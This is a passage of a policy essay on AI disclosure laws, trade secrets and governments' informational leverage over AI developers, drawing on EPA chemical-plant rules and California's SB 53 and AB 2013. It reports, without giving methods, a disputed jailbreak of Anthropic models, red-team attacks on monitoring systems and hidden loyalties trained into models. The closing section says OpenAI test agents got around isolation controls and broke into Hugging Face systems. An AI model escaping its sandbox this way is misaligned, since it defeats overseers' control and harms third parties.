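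The choice between the two matters a lot for informational leverage, but less for Plan A as a whole. In a comment under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a co-author wrote that total research transparency was not a "load bearing" part of the plan and that laxer versions would fit it. The deal could therefore go ahead and still leave governments with exclusive knowledge.

Few other proposals go as far. Cotra supports total transparency but says it would be very hard to achieve, because the world's most powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. By September she was arguing more generally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment.

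Proposals also differ over who should know how far companies have automated their own AI research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a roughly 50% chance that companies will automate the whole process by the end of 2028. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that companies share such information publicly. The blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would instead make safety frameworks public but keep what the federal government learns about research automation confidential. That design would give the government exclusive knowledge of one of the most sensitive subjects in the industry.

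### A regulator accused of punishing a company

*AI 2040* applies its plan to the abuse of official power. It describes a hypothetical regulator, biased or corrupt, who uses the office to punish disfavored companies or to impose an ideology on the country's AI industry. It also describes a company that complains of this treatment when the regulator has in fact responded reasonably to the evidence and is enforcing the law to keep people safe. Without that evidence, neither the public nor a court can tell the two cases apart. If the research records were open, both could look at what the company had done and judge whether the regulator had applied the rules fairly.

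Kokotajlo added in his interview with Lawfare that publication would make it easier to notice unequal treatment of companies. If a regulator punished one company and left another alone, anyone could check whether the two had been doing much the same thing.

The export-control directive that Anthropic received in June is the closest real case. Under total research transparency, independent researchers with a description of the disputed jailbreak could have compared Anthropic's models with its rivals'. They might still not have learned why officials acted, because the logs record what happens in data centers, not in government offices. *AI 2040* does promise that the public will see what regulators are doing and why. But the policy researcher Séb Krier, whose critique appears at length in the first version of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, doubts that anyone who wrote this understands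 how the Chinese state works.

In this example, publication protects honest regulators as much as it protects companies. If the records supported the regulator, the company's complaint would fail and the regulator could press its case harder. Publication would therefore expose unfair pressure while leaving fair pressure intact or even strengthening it.

The least developed part of the authors' case is the premise that courts and legislators will act once outsiders have noticed something. In a scene set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that learns on the job from relatively little data. Companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice, and a frantic conversation begins. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such a disagreement between governments. The authors suggest that courts might serve as a "backstop" against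 bad domestic regulators, a suggestion Krier describes as reinventing judicial review. They also list domestic governance in the United States as a subject for more work in *Additional research for Plan A*.

### Ending the leverage, reducing it or exposing its abuse

Suppose an official wants a two-month delay and has secret information that helps to get it. If publication ends the leverage, the information no longer helps the official get any delay. If publication reduces the leverage, the official might get two weeks. If publication only makes abuse visible, the official might still get the full two months, but outsiders could tell whether the delay was justified. Visibility could also reduce the leverage, because officials who expect to be challenged may ask for less, but this again depends on someone being willing to challenge them.

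Kokotajlo's 2025 essay supports only the most modest of these conclusions. He concedes that, even with his measures in place, "the same tiny group of biased people" would make the important decisions. But many more people could criticize them, and he thinks a small group would be less likely to gain unprecedented power if the rest of society knew what was happening.

*AI 2040* goes further. Its reply to Krier says that the government's ability to "bully" AI companies would go down compared with today. It gives the example that the executive branch can now put export controls on a model without the public seeing how it reached the decision, or whether the model was more dangerous than its competitors. The reply claims that publication reduces official power, but the example by itself supports only the weaker claim that the public could recognize a bad decision. *AI 2040* also points out that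 the president already has emergency powers over companies as well as export controls, and it does not suggest that publication would remove either.

They come closest to claiming that publication would end a government's power when they discuss secret loyalties, which are hidden agendas trained into a model. If the training process is on record, they expect this danger to almost disappear, whether it comes from companies or governments, unless the United States and China collude to keep secrets from the world. But secretly ordering a company to alter a model is different from using exclusive knowledge to win a concession. None of these texts claims that publication would neutralize informational leverage as a whole.

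The plan also relies on government monitors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that each country would move its chips to licensed data centers, where the other could send auditors to confirm that the monitoring technology was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. If the auditors were careless or dishonest, the public logs could be incomplete without most outsiders knowing. On-site auditors would presumably also see the internal records first, while the public competed for its share of a narrow channel.

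Krier objects that the monitoring is designed to catch a country breaking the agreement and does little to prevent a government from abusing its power. The reply to him says that the US government can already see into data centers if it wants to, so the equipment would mainly let foreign governments and the public see in too. One of the reply's authors nevertheless accepted, in a comment on it, that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects them to handle it badly. Having several governments watch is part of the answer. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that monitors might come from Singapore and Switzerland as well as from the United States and China. An American official could then be the only one to know something about a developer only if the other countries' monitors missed it or kept quiet.

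## Information too dangerous to publish

The argument for disclosure assumes that developers can publish the facts that matter. Some of those facts could help a person make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and hardly anyone thinks developers should publish them. If the information that only a government holds is often this dangerous, a disclosure law will leave much of that government's advantage in place.

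The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its usual name in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the kinds he lists apply here. A data hazard comes from specific material, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a capable person to work out the details. Showing that something is possible can have this effect. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a promising method of doing harm that is already public, which helps attackers choose from a huge number of methods, most of them poor. An enemy hazard is the broader risk that an adversary becomes stronger by learning something. Bostrom also lists risks to a company's intellectual property, which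 raise separate legal questions.

Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of openness. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude the secret is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Five levels of detail

Whether a finding is too dangerous to publish depends largely on how much of it the developer publishes. Suppose a company discovers before release that its model gives beginners substantial help toward building a biological weapon and is also good at breaking into computer systems. The company could publish each finding at any of five levels of detail. The figures in the table are invented.

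| Level of detail | Biological finding | Cyber finding |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | The model gives beginners more help than the company's safety framework allows | The model can attack well-defended systems without human help |
| Score | Beginners with the model completed 60% of the test tasks; beginners without it completed 25% | The model broke into 14 of 20 test systems |
| Test method | Who the beginners were, what kinds of task they attempted and how experts graded them | What defenses the test systems had and how many attempts the model got |
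| Transcripts | Everything the beginners asked and the model answered | Every command the model issued, including failed attempts |
| Working procedure | Instructions that would succeed in a laboratory | Code that breaks into a product people use |

Once a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, legislators know to ask about it, and a court can later find that the company knew of the danger. Attackers also learn which model is worth stealing or tricking. This attention hazard is probably small, since people who follow the field already expect the strongest models to be the most dangerous.

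The score lets a legislator compare the model with its rivals, or with what beginners can do using a search engine. Attackers can also use it to rank models. At least one developer has accepted that risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, and disclosed a significant leap in its cyber capabilities, before releasing the model.

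Serious disagreements often begin with the test method. If the "beginners" were biology graduates, or the test systems lacked the defenses that real companies use, the scores mean much less. A court could find these faults from a general description of the test, which would give an attacker little help. The exact biological tasks are more sensitive, because an attacker could learn from them which steps experts consider hardest and concentrate on those. Publishing the tasks could also spoil the test, since developers might train later models on them, deliberately or not. Publishing a cyber test is less risky if the evaluators built the target systems themselves.

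Transcripts would settle many arguments that a description of the method leaves open. A court's expert could see whether the model supplied a step the beginner was missing or repeated what any textbook contains, and whether it broke into a system alone or after a hint. But transcripts may also contain correct answers to dangerous questions and the wording that got past the model's safeguards. The company can redact the answers, but in the biological case the dispute is about how good those answers were, so redacting them removes the evidence. Transcripts of attacks on systems built for testing are easier to publish. Transcripts of attacks on real products become much safer to publish once the maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix.

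The working procedure is the part of a finding most useful to an attacker, but a court would rarely need it made public, because an expert could test it privately and testify about the result. Exploit code becomes much less useful to attackers as users install the fix, but a biological procedure stays dangerous until there is a good defense against what it produces, which may take many years.

A law can therefore usually require developers to publish the threshold, the score and a general account of the test. This removes some of a government's leverage, because customers and investors would react mainly to the main finding, and once that is public an official has little left to threaten to reveal. But when an agency calls a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees, the dispute is mostly about the test method and the transcripts, which are much riskier to publish.

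Charnock and colleagues propose a similar division for models that companies use internally. The public would get only high-level or redacted summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get more sensitive details through secure channels. They worry, for example, that describing a company's safeguards could help an adversary or a misaligned model evade them. This is sensible security policy, but it makes the regulator one of the few outsiders who can check the public summaries.

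### The chemical plants' worst-case scenarios

The United States has had a similar exception for its chemical industry for more than 25 years. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One part, the off-site consequence analysis, describes hypothetical accidents, including a worst case, and their effects beyond the plant's fence. In 2000 the rule covered more than 15,000 plants. EPA wanted the public to see the plans because it believed informed neighbors and local officials would work with plants to prevent accidents, and it designed an electronic form that could be posted online.

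The FBI and other law enforcement and intelligence officials objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a plant to attack, according to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000). EPA posted the plans without the scenarios, but anyone could still request the scenarios in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and then post them.

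Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which exempted the scenarios from information requests for one year. During that year the president had to assess the terrorism risk of posting them and the safety benefits of disclosing them, and then issue rules that would, "in the opinion of the President", minimize accidents, crime and harm to public health. The exemption would continue if the rules came out on time, and they came out one day before the deadline.

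EPA relied on an existing public register of toxic emissions to assess the benefits of disclosure. Plants that the press had labeled the worst polluters appeared to have cut their emissions significantly more than other plants. EPA concluded that disclosing the scenarios would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. Some commenters replied that economic incentives and other regulations had caused most of the cuts, and the agencies agreed that publicity was only one factor.

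The Department of Justice assessed the danger in *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000). It counted more than 7,000 worst-case toxic scenarios in which over 1,000 people lived within the affected distance, and found that some of the information would help terrorists choose targets or do more damage. Neither assessment quantified the risk or the benefit of disclosure. The agencies said they had too little time and data to do so.

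As a compromise, people may read the scenarios on paper in federal reading rooms. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* explains that visitors can see scenarios for up to 10 plants a month anywhere in the country, plus all plants that could affect the area where they live or work. They must show identification and sign in, and they may take notes but not make copies. Most of EPA's own rooms require visitors to make an appointment and request specific plants several days ahead. Online, people can enter an address and learn whether an accident at one or more plants could affect it, which is roughly like learning that an AI model has crossed a threshold.

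Hardly anyone uses the 55 rooms the government set up. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 visits from 2022 through 2024, or 12 a year. Those visitors could have seen scenarios for at most 120 plants a year outside their own areas, about 1% of the 11,510 plants registered in 2023. EPA says there are few visits partly because a website called Right to Know made them unnecessary. But the low number is weak evidence that people don't want the information. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes loosening the program's rules, acknowledges that there are few rooms and that they are generally not close to the communities an accident might affect.

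Access to the rest of the plans has also shrunk, though Congress never restricted it. EPA has acknowledged that it once limited access to its whole database, although the law restricted only the scenarios. In 2024 it released a Public Data Tool that put most of the other material online, but the tool came down in April 2025. In the February 2026 proposal, EPA suggested restoring it without its map and with searches only by county or plant name. EPA also asked for comments on the alternative of taking the tool offline permanently, though it noted that withholding the data might violate the rule that agencies must post frequently requested records.

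EPA gave security as a reason for these limits, but in the same document it said it knew of no new data linking the availability of sensitive plan data to crime or deliberate releases. It also cited a database that recorded no terrorist event at a North American processing plant since the 1970s. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, last updated in July 2026, described the tool as still offline and the final rule as pending.

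Chernila and Pacenza (2026) object that EPA still relies on the Justice Department's 2000 assessment, in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research*, comments written for an advocacy group. They also cite a March 2026 explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, whose plan had gone offline with the tool. Residents could in principle have asked to see the plan in a reading room in nearby Beaumont, but that would be little help in an emergency.

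None of this is evidence that officials used the scenarios to pressure plants. The Act fines officials who disclose scenarios without authorization, and it lets owners publish their own, so a plant threatened with disclosure can release the information first. But the Act also forbids officials to publish any statewide or national ranking of plants based on the scenarios. A company that thought regulators were treating it more harshly than its competitors would therefore have trouble proving it, even though the regulators could easily make the comparison.

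### Who decides what is too dangerous

Congress let the president decide how to balance danger against openness, and he delegated the decision to the attorney general and the head of the EPA. When commenters criticized the two assessments, the agencies answered the main criticisms but said that Congress had meant the public to evaluate the assessments only on whether they adequately supported the rule. The risk assessment had required expert judgment about national security, where presidents typically have broad discretion. The executive branch therefore decided both what was too dangerous to release and how far the public could challenge its reasons.

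A similar exception in an AI disclosure law could restore the advantage the law was meant to remove. Suppose developers must publish the evidence behind their safety findings, except for anything an agency considers too dangerous. The agency says that a model failed a biological test and lets the developer announce that the model crossed a threshold, but blocks publication of the transcripts. The public then hears an alarming finding it cannot check, so the agency may be in a stronger position than when the whole finding was secret.

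The central difficulty in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models was that outsiders needed to see the jailbreak demonstration to judge whether Anthropic or the officials were right, but nobody could be sure it was safe to publish until that was settled. Publishing it would have done almost no harm if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak had turned up only minor, already known flaws, but could have been reckless if the officials were right about the danger.

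Officials also have reasons to be too cautious, since they are blamed when publication makes a disaster possible but seldom when they keep a secret unnecessarily. In a footnote to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that the executive branch and the leaders of AI projects will both tend to exaggerate the downsides of openness. If so, letting developers decide what to withhold solves only part of the problem. California lets developers make their own redactions, which gives the state no automatic advantage, but a company could use the same power to hide embarrassing test results by calling them security risks.

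Even total research transparency, the most radical proposal in *AI 2040*, makes an exception for information that should not be public. That information goes into an opaque database, and someone has to decide what belongs there.

### Ways to narrow the exception

Kokotajlo thinks much of this secrecy fails against China, its intended target, because he expects China's government to find out what American projects are doing anyway. A published safety case would mostly contain information that the Chinese government already had from spying and hacking, or could not use to speed up its own AI work.

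This is a good argument for publishing thresholds, scores and safety cases. It is much weaker for transcripts and working procedures, because a foreign government may know that a model can design something dangerous but not have the design itself. The argument also doesn't apply to small groups with no spies, which are a large part of the worry about biological weapons. Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn some things sooner.

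*AI 2040* gives rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress (better methods of building and training AI) would leak under different levels of secrecy. The estimate is about 67% under total research transparency and about 47% under filtered transparency, where ideas would leak mainly through researchers who go home. It falls to about 14% under algorithmic security, a stricter regime in which researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot communicate with anyone outside.

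On these figures, filtering would prevent only 30% of the leakage that total transparency allows, and confining people would prevent 79%. The team members say they are not security experts and would welcome other forecasts. They still recommend total transparency because they worry more about bad regulation than about hidden projects.

If the estimates are roughly right, a government that restricts publication to protect training methods gains fairly little security unless it also confines the researchers. But the estimates are of little use for judging weapons information. A rival with half of the new training methods can build a somewhat better model, whereas a laboratory procedure may be useless until it is complete, and then disastrous. The strictest regime also increases the government's informational advantage, since outsiders would have to trust the few auditors inside.

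Delaying publication is a better answer for the cyber finding. O'Brien and colleagues based their early-warning system loosely on the practice of software researchers, who give the maker time to fix a flaw before the public hears about it. Once the flaw is fixed, most of the evidence can be published. In their biological scenario, an improvement to an open-source design tool gives people meaningful help in designing pathogens, and governments track the progress and gradually develop countermeasures. That process has no clear end point, so nobody can say in advance when it would be safe to publish the details.

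Charnock and colleagues propose a short delay before publishing less dangerous facts, such as which family of models an internal model belongs to. Auditors and regulators would get these facts first, so the government would have an informational advantage over the public for as long as the delay lasts. A legislature can limit this advantage with a fixed deadline, but if officials can extend it whenever they believe the danger continues, they regain control over when the information is published.

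People outside the executive branch could also examine the dangerous material and publish only their conclusions. The 1999 Act partly allows this by letting qualified researchers, including some from industry and public interest groups, obtain the scenarios with the plants' names attached, provided they do not pass them on. Private evaluators already do something similar in AI. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. From 2028, Illinois's independent auditors will be able to see developers' unredacted documents.

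A judge, legislative committee or auditor with this kind of access could report whether the transcripts supported an agency's claim without publishing them. The agency would no longer be the only outsider that knew what the transcripts showed, and a developer could ask one of these reviewers to check a doubtful claim. In disputes about dangerous capabilities, this would probably reduce the government's leverage more than publishing another score would.

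The weakness is in who chooses the reviewers and what they see. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation. If the material is classified, the executive usually decides who gets a clearance. It can use that power as a bargaining tool, and it could refuse a clearance to a reviewer it expects to disagree. If the government ran the test, reviewers would also need the government's records, which a law that binds only developers would not require it to release.

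## Trade secrets and the legal limits of compelled publication

Developers keep some facts private because competitors would profit from them, whether or not anyone could misuse them. A company can share such a secret with an agency in confidence and keep its property right, but it loses that right if it publishes the secret. Companies therefore have a reason to tell governments things they won't tell the public, and legislators writing a disclosure law have to decide how much of this secrecy to allow.

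### What counts as a trade secret

Information is a trade secret if its owner has kept it secret, for example with security measures and confidentiality agreements, and it is commercially valuable because competitors don't have it. Hattingh (2025) gives these two general requirements in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* and adds that virtually any information can meet them. Courts often decide whether something qualifies only after a dispute has begun. Until then, a company has an incentive to treat anything that arguably qualifies as if it did.

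In AI, trade secrets can include a model's architecture, its training data, the computing power behind it, research ideas and even the knowledge that some method does not work. The fact that a company is pursuing a capability, or has achieved it, can also be a trade secret, and Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo wanted companies to announce that same fact as soon as they observed it. A company's claim to secrecy is strongest before it releases the model, because customers can see much of what a released model can do. During that period, California's Office of Emergency Services may already be receiving confidential summaries of the model's risks.

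Test methods can also qualify as trade secrets. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new, efficient safety test that any competitor could copy after learning its basic premise. The developer might redact the whole procedure and still comply fully with a disclosure law, so readers would learn that the model had passed a test but not what the test was.

AI companies rely on trade secrecy partly because they have few alternatives. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that model weights lack the human author that copyright requires, because a mathematical process produces them, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a description of a new algorithm. Competitors can also learn a lot from small disclosures, and an outsider who knows how a company collects its data may be able to plant manipulated material where the company will collect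 it.

Trade secret protection has limits. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that specific instructions are easier to defend as trade secrets than general descriptions, which give less away. Bad news is probably a weak trade secret too. If a model fails a safety test, the news may drive customers away, but it teaches competitors little unless it also reveals how the developer built the safeguard. An official who wanted to threaten a company with exposure would be most interested in this kind of fact. Read strictly, trade secret law therefore leaves legislators room to remove that threat by requiring disclosure, though in practice developers make the first decision about what counts as a trade secret.

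### Who sees the full text

California's SB 53 lets developers make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published document must describe each redaction and justify it as far as the reason for secrecy allows. SB 53 has no special procedure for challenging a redaction. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act, which run up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could presumably argue that an unnecessary redaction breaks the duty to publish, and because developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, such a case would be easier to prove. A journalist who suspects a company of hiding bad results behind trade secrecy can complain but cannot force anyone to review the redacted passage.

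These redactions keep information from the public without giving the state an advantage, unlike the confidential reports on incidents and internal use. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, the short incident form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Officials may therefore know little more than that an incident occurred, though even that could worry a company. The office's yearly summary of incidents must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

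In Illinois, private auditors will be able to read the unredacted documents. Hattingh (2025) examined earlier bills, including ones in Illinois and Michigan that also relied on auditors, and doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to test disputed trade secret claims. The same doubt applies to the law Illinois enacted, because the developer still hires the auditor.

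The New York bill of that time would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted safety plan. Legislators later rewrote much of the bill, so this provision doesn't show what the RAISE Act itself requires. But it illustrates how a disclosure law can create exclusive knowledge. If an agency can read passages the public can't, every redaction adds to what only the company and the state know. A developer that redacts heavily to protect itself from competitors then has more to fear from the agency. The EU's Code of Practice appears to produce a similar gap between what regulators and the public can read.

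Oregon has run such a system for drug prices since 2018. Manufacturers must report their costs, profits and reasons for large price increases to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services. The department posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless it decides the public interest requires disclosure. Manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, according to the federal appeals judge Lucy Koh (2025) in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500, by the drug industry's count, and the department had published none of the claimed secrets.

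Oregon is also a major purchaser of prescription drugs, and its legislature wanted public and private purchasers to use the disclosures to negotiate discounts. The published figures help all of these purchasers, but only the state has the figures withheld from the public. This does not show that the state's drug buyers have used the withheld figures or can even see them.

### Requests for federal records

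The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency has obtained from a person or company. In many cases, courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper requested data on how much each store received from the federal food-stamp program.

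The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would also have required a showing of genuine harm.

Meeting this standard is easier than proving a trade secret because the developer does not have to show that competitors would gain anything. The confidentiality terms for federal access under Executive Order 14409 would supply the assurance. The exemption does not cover information the government generates itself, so officials who want to withhold their own test results usually need another reason, such as classification, which the order uses for the cyber benchmark.

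The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets lets an agency withhold records but does not forbid it to release them. The Trade Secrets Act, however, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authorization. That makes a threat to leak a developer's secrets less believable, but it doesn't stop officials from using what they know in other ways.

### When publication becomes a taking

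A legislature could try to solve the problem by abolishing the trade secret exemption and requiring developers to publish everything relevant to safety. It would have to deal with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court has considered an alleged taking of trade secrets only once, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

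To sell its pesticides across state lines, Monsanto had to register them with the federal government and submit their formulas, along with health, safety and environmental data. The Court first held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property. It then asked whether Monsanto had invested based on a reasonable expectation that EPA would keep its data secret. Courts normally weigh this expectation alongside the economic damage and the character of the government's action, but here the Court found it decisive. Because Congress had changed the secrecy rules twice, the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data.

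| When Monsanto filed the data | What the pesticide statute said about secrecy | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1972 amendments | Nothing | No |
| Between the 1972 and 1978 amendments | EPA could not publish data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After the 1978 amendments | EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data even if they were trade secrets | No |

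Between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto filed its data under an explicit government promise of secrecy. After 1978, the company knew that EPA might publish its safety data, but filed anyway to get a registration. If it valued its secrets more than the American market, it could sell only abroad. For data filed before 1972, the Court reasoned that the government's silence did not amount to a promise of secrecy, especially in an industry that had long been a matter of public concern. The Court did not forbid publication even of the data filed between 1972 and 1978, but left Monsanto to seek compensation.

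This would make it hard for a state to publish AI reports it had already received in confidence. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers to submit internal-use summaries "confidentially", so a developer could argue that it had filed under a promise much like the one Monsanto received. California could more safely change the terms for future reports if it announced the new terms first, but officials would still have exclusive knowledge of the earlier reports.

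A company may have a protected expectation even without a promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish cigarette ingredients if that could reduce public health risks. Hattingh says the court inferred the expectation from a long legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. According to Musser, the two judges in the majority had different reasons. One thought publication would wipe out the secret's value, which is a taking in itself, and the other weighed the usual factors. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts law also gave tobacco companies no way to claim compensation, whereas the pesticide law provided for arbitration.

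The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Oregon, followed *Monsanto* when it upheld Oregon's drug law in August 2025. Koh's opinion compares the law to the pesticide rules after 1978, because manufacturers knew from the start that Oregon might publish their secrets and could choose not to sell there. It rejects the claim that every possible publication would be a taking, but says that expectations will vary with the secret and the public interest at stake. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, told the Supreme Court that under this ruling manufacturers can never bring takings claims, but the opinion is narrower than that.

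The Supreme Court has not decided whether to take the case. On June 22, 2026, it asked for the federal government's views, Morgan (2026) reported in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, written for a legal foundation that opposes the Oregon law. Morgan cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears about 70% to 75% of such cases. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had filed a brief in March, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026).

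Even if the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands, it may not extend to models that developers use only internally. Monsanto got a registration in return for its data, and drug companies get to sell in Oregon. A developer that keeps a model to itself neither seeks registration nor sells the model, so it would get less in return if a law forced it to publish trade secrets about the model. The state's informational advantage over the public also tends to be largest for internal models.

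### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI that Californians can use. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law applies to models released since 2022.

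xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a short summary the next day that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their own summaries by January.

xAI made two takings arguments. One was that publication would destroy its trade secrets outright, which would be a taking whatever the law's purpose. Hattingh knew of no trade secrets case in which this argument had succeeded, although Musser's account suggests that one of the *Philip Morris* judges accepted it. The other was that the law at least damaged the secrets enough to fail the test that weighs expectations, economic harm and the character of the government's action. Hattingh thought both would be hard to win because the summary is so general. A company with a clever new way of filtering data can tell the public that it filters its data without explaining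 how.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI's claims too abstract. The company described what AI developers in general might want to hide but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. The decision therefore leaves largely open how a court would treat a law that demanded precise details from a company that could specify what it would lose.

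The company also argued that California was compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Courts are usually very skeptical of laws that compel speech, but they apply a milder test to commercial speech, under which the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Bernal thought that AB 2013 probably concerned commercial speech, since it helps people choose among AI products, but he found too little evidence on whether it required more disclosure than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, which is not enough for a preliminary injunction.

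*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. The district court has paused the rest of the case, and the duty to publish remains in force. One of the appeals judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

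Speech law could affect informational leverage if courts distinguish between reports on released and unreleased models. The Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech because they concerned drugs that people could buy. It is less clear that a court would treat a report on an unreleased model the same way, since the model has no customers to inform.

Courts have also tended to prefer laws under which a company files information with the government and the government publishes it. Koh's opinion cites several cases in which courts reasoned that this spares the company from delivering the state's message itself. A legislature that wanted to guard against First Amendment challenges might therefore route disclosure through an agency. But the agency would then see everything before the public did, and would probably also decide what to publish.

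### Letting someone contest a redaction

In a 2025 article, Hattingh proposes a public-interest override that would bar a developer from redacting a trade secret if people needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's protections against them. The developer could still redact the passage for security reasons. Because the developer would be the first to apply this rule, Hattingh also wants the state to be able to contest the developer's decisions.

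Under the proposed procedure, the developer would send its redactions and the reasons for them to the attorney general, who would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to give the public the information. The developer would then release a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let members of the public petition it to do so.

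This would be better than only requiring developers to justify redactions. A California developer can probably meet that requirement with a phrase such as "proprietary evaluation method", which gives readers almost no information. An early override would also help the state in court, because companies would have known about it when they made their investments, as Monsanto did after 1978. Musser recommends adding a way for companies to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court would have less reason to strike down the whole law.

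The procedure would, however, give the state a new discretionary power. If California's developers had to submit their redactions for review, the attorney general would read every hidden passage, which no state official routinely does now, and could choose which redactions to challenge. An attorney general who wanted a company to postpone a release could let a doubtful redaction stand in exchange. The disclosure law itself would have created this leverage, which is informational by the publication test because there would be nothing to trade if the passage were already public.

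The power to publish is also more threatening than the power to leak. In the earlier worked example, the threat to reveal a weakness was worth $60 million because it carried a 30% chance of a $200 million loss. If an override let the official lawfully order publication, and this raised the chance to 80%, the threat would be worth $160 million. Oregon's department had not defined when the public interest requires it to publish a drug company's secrets. When a judge asked whether the pending lawsuit had influenced the department's decisions not to publish any secrets, the state's lawyer said that was "possible".

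Legislators could limit this discretion by requiring that every redaction be reviewed by a fixed date, with published reasons for each decision. Hattingh mentions that an independent administrative body could review the redactions instead of the attorney general. That body would still know the secrets it allowed companies to keep, but if it had no say over releases, contracts or enforcement, it would have much less to bargain for.

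## Whether equal access to documents gives equal knowledge

Even if a legislature settled every dispute about redaction, and officials and the public read the same reports on the same day, officials could still know more. A report leaves out most of the evidence behind it, while a government can test models itself and may have had access to a model for a month before the report came out. Publication removes the government's advantage only if outsiders can understand what developers publish, and can do so in time. In 2026 a few teams of outside researchers tried to do this with unusually good access.

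### The Hugging Face reports

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype not intended for release, could attack software. Agents running on these models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that includes some embarrassing facts. In late June, for example, a monitoring tool had flagged related activity in an earlier test, and on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

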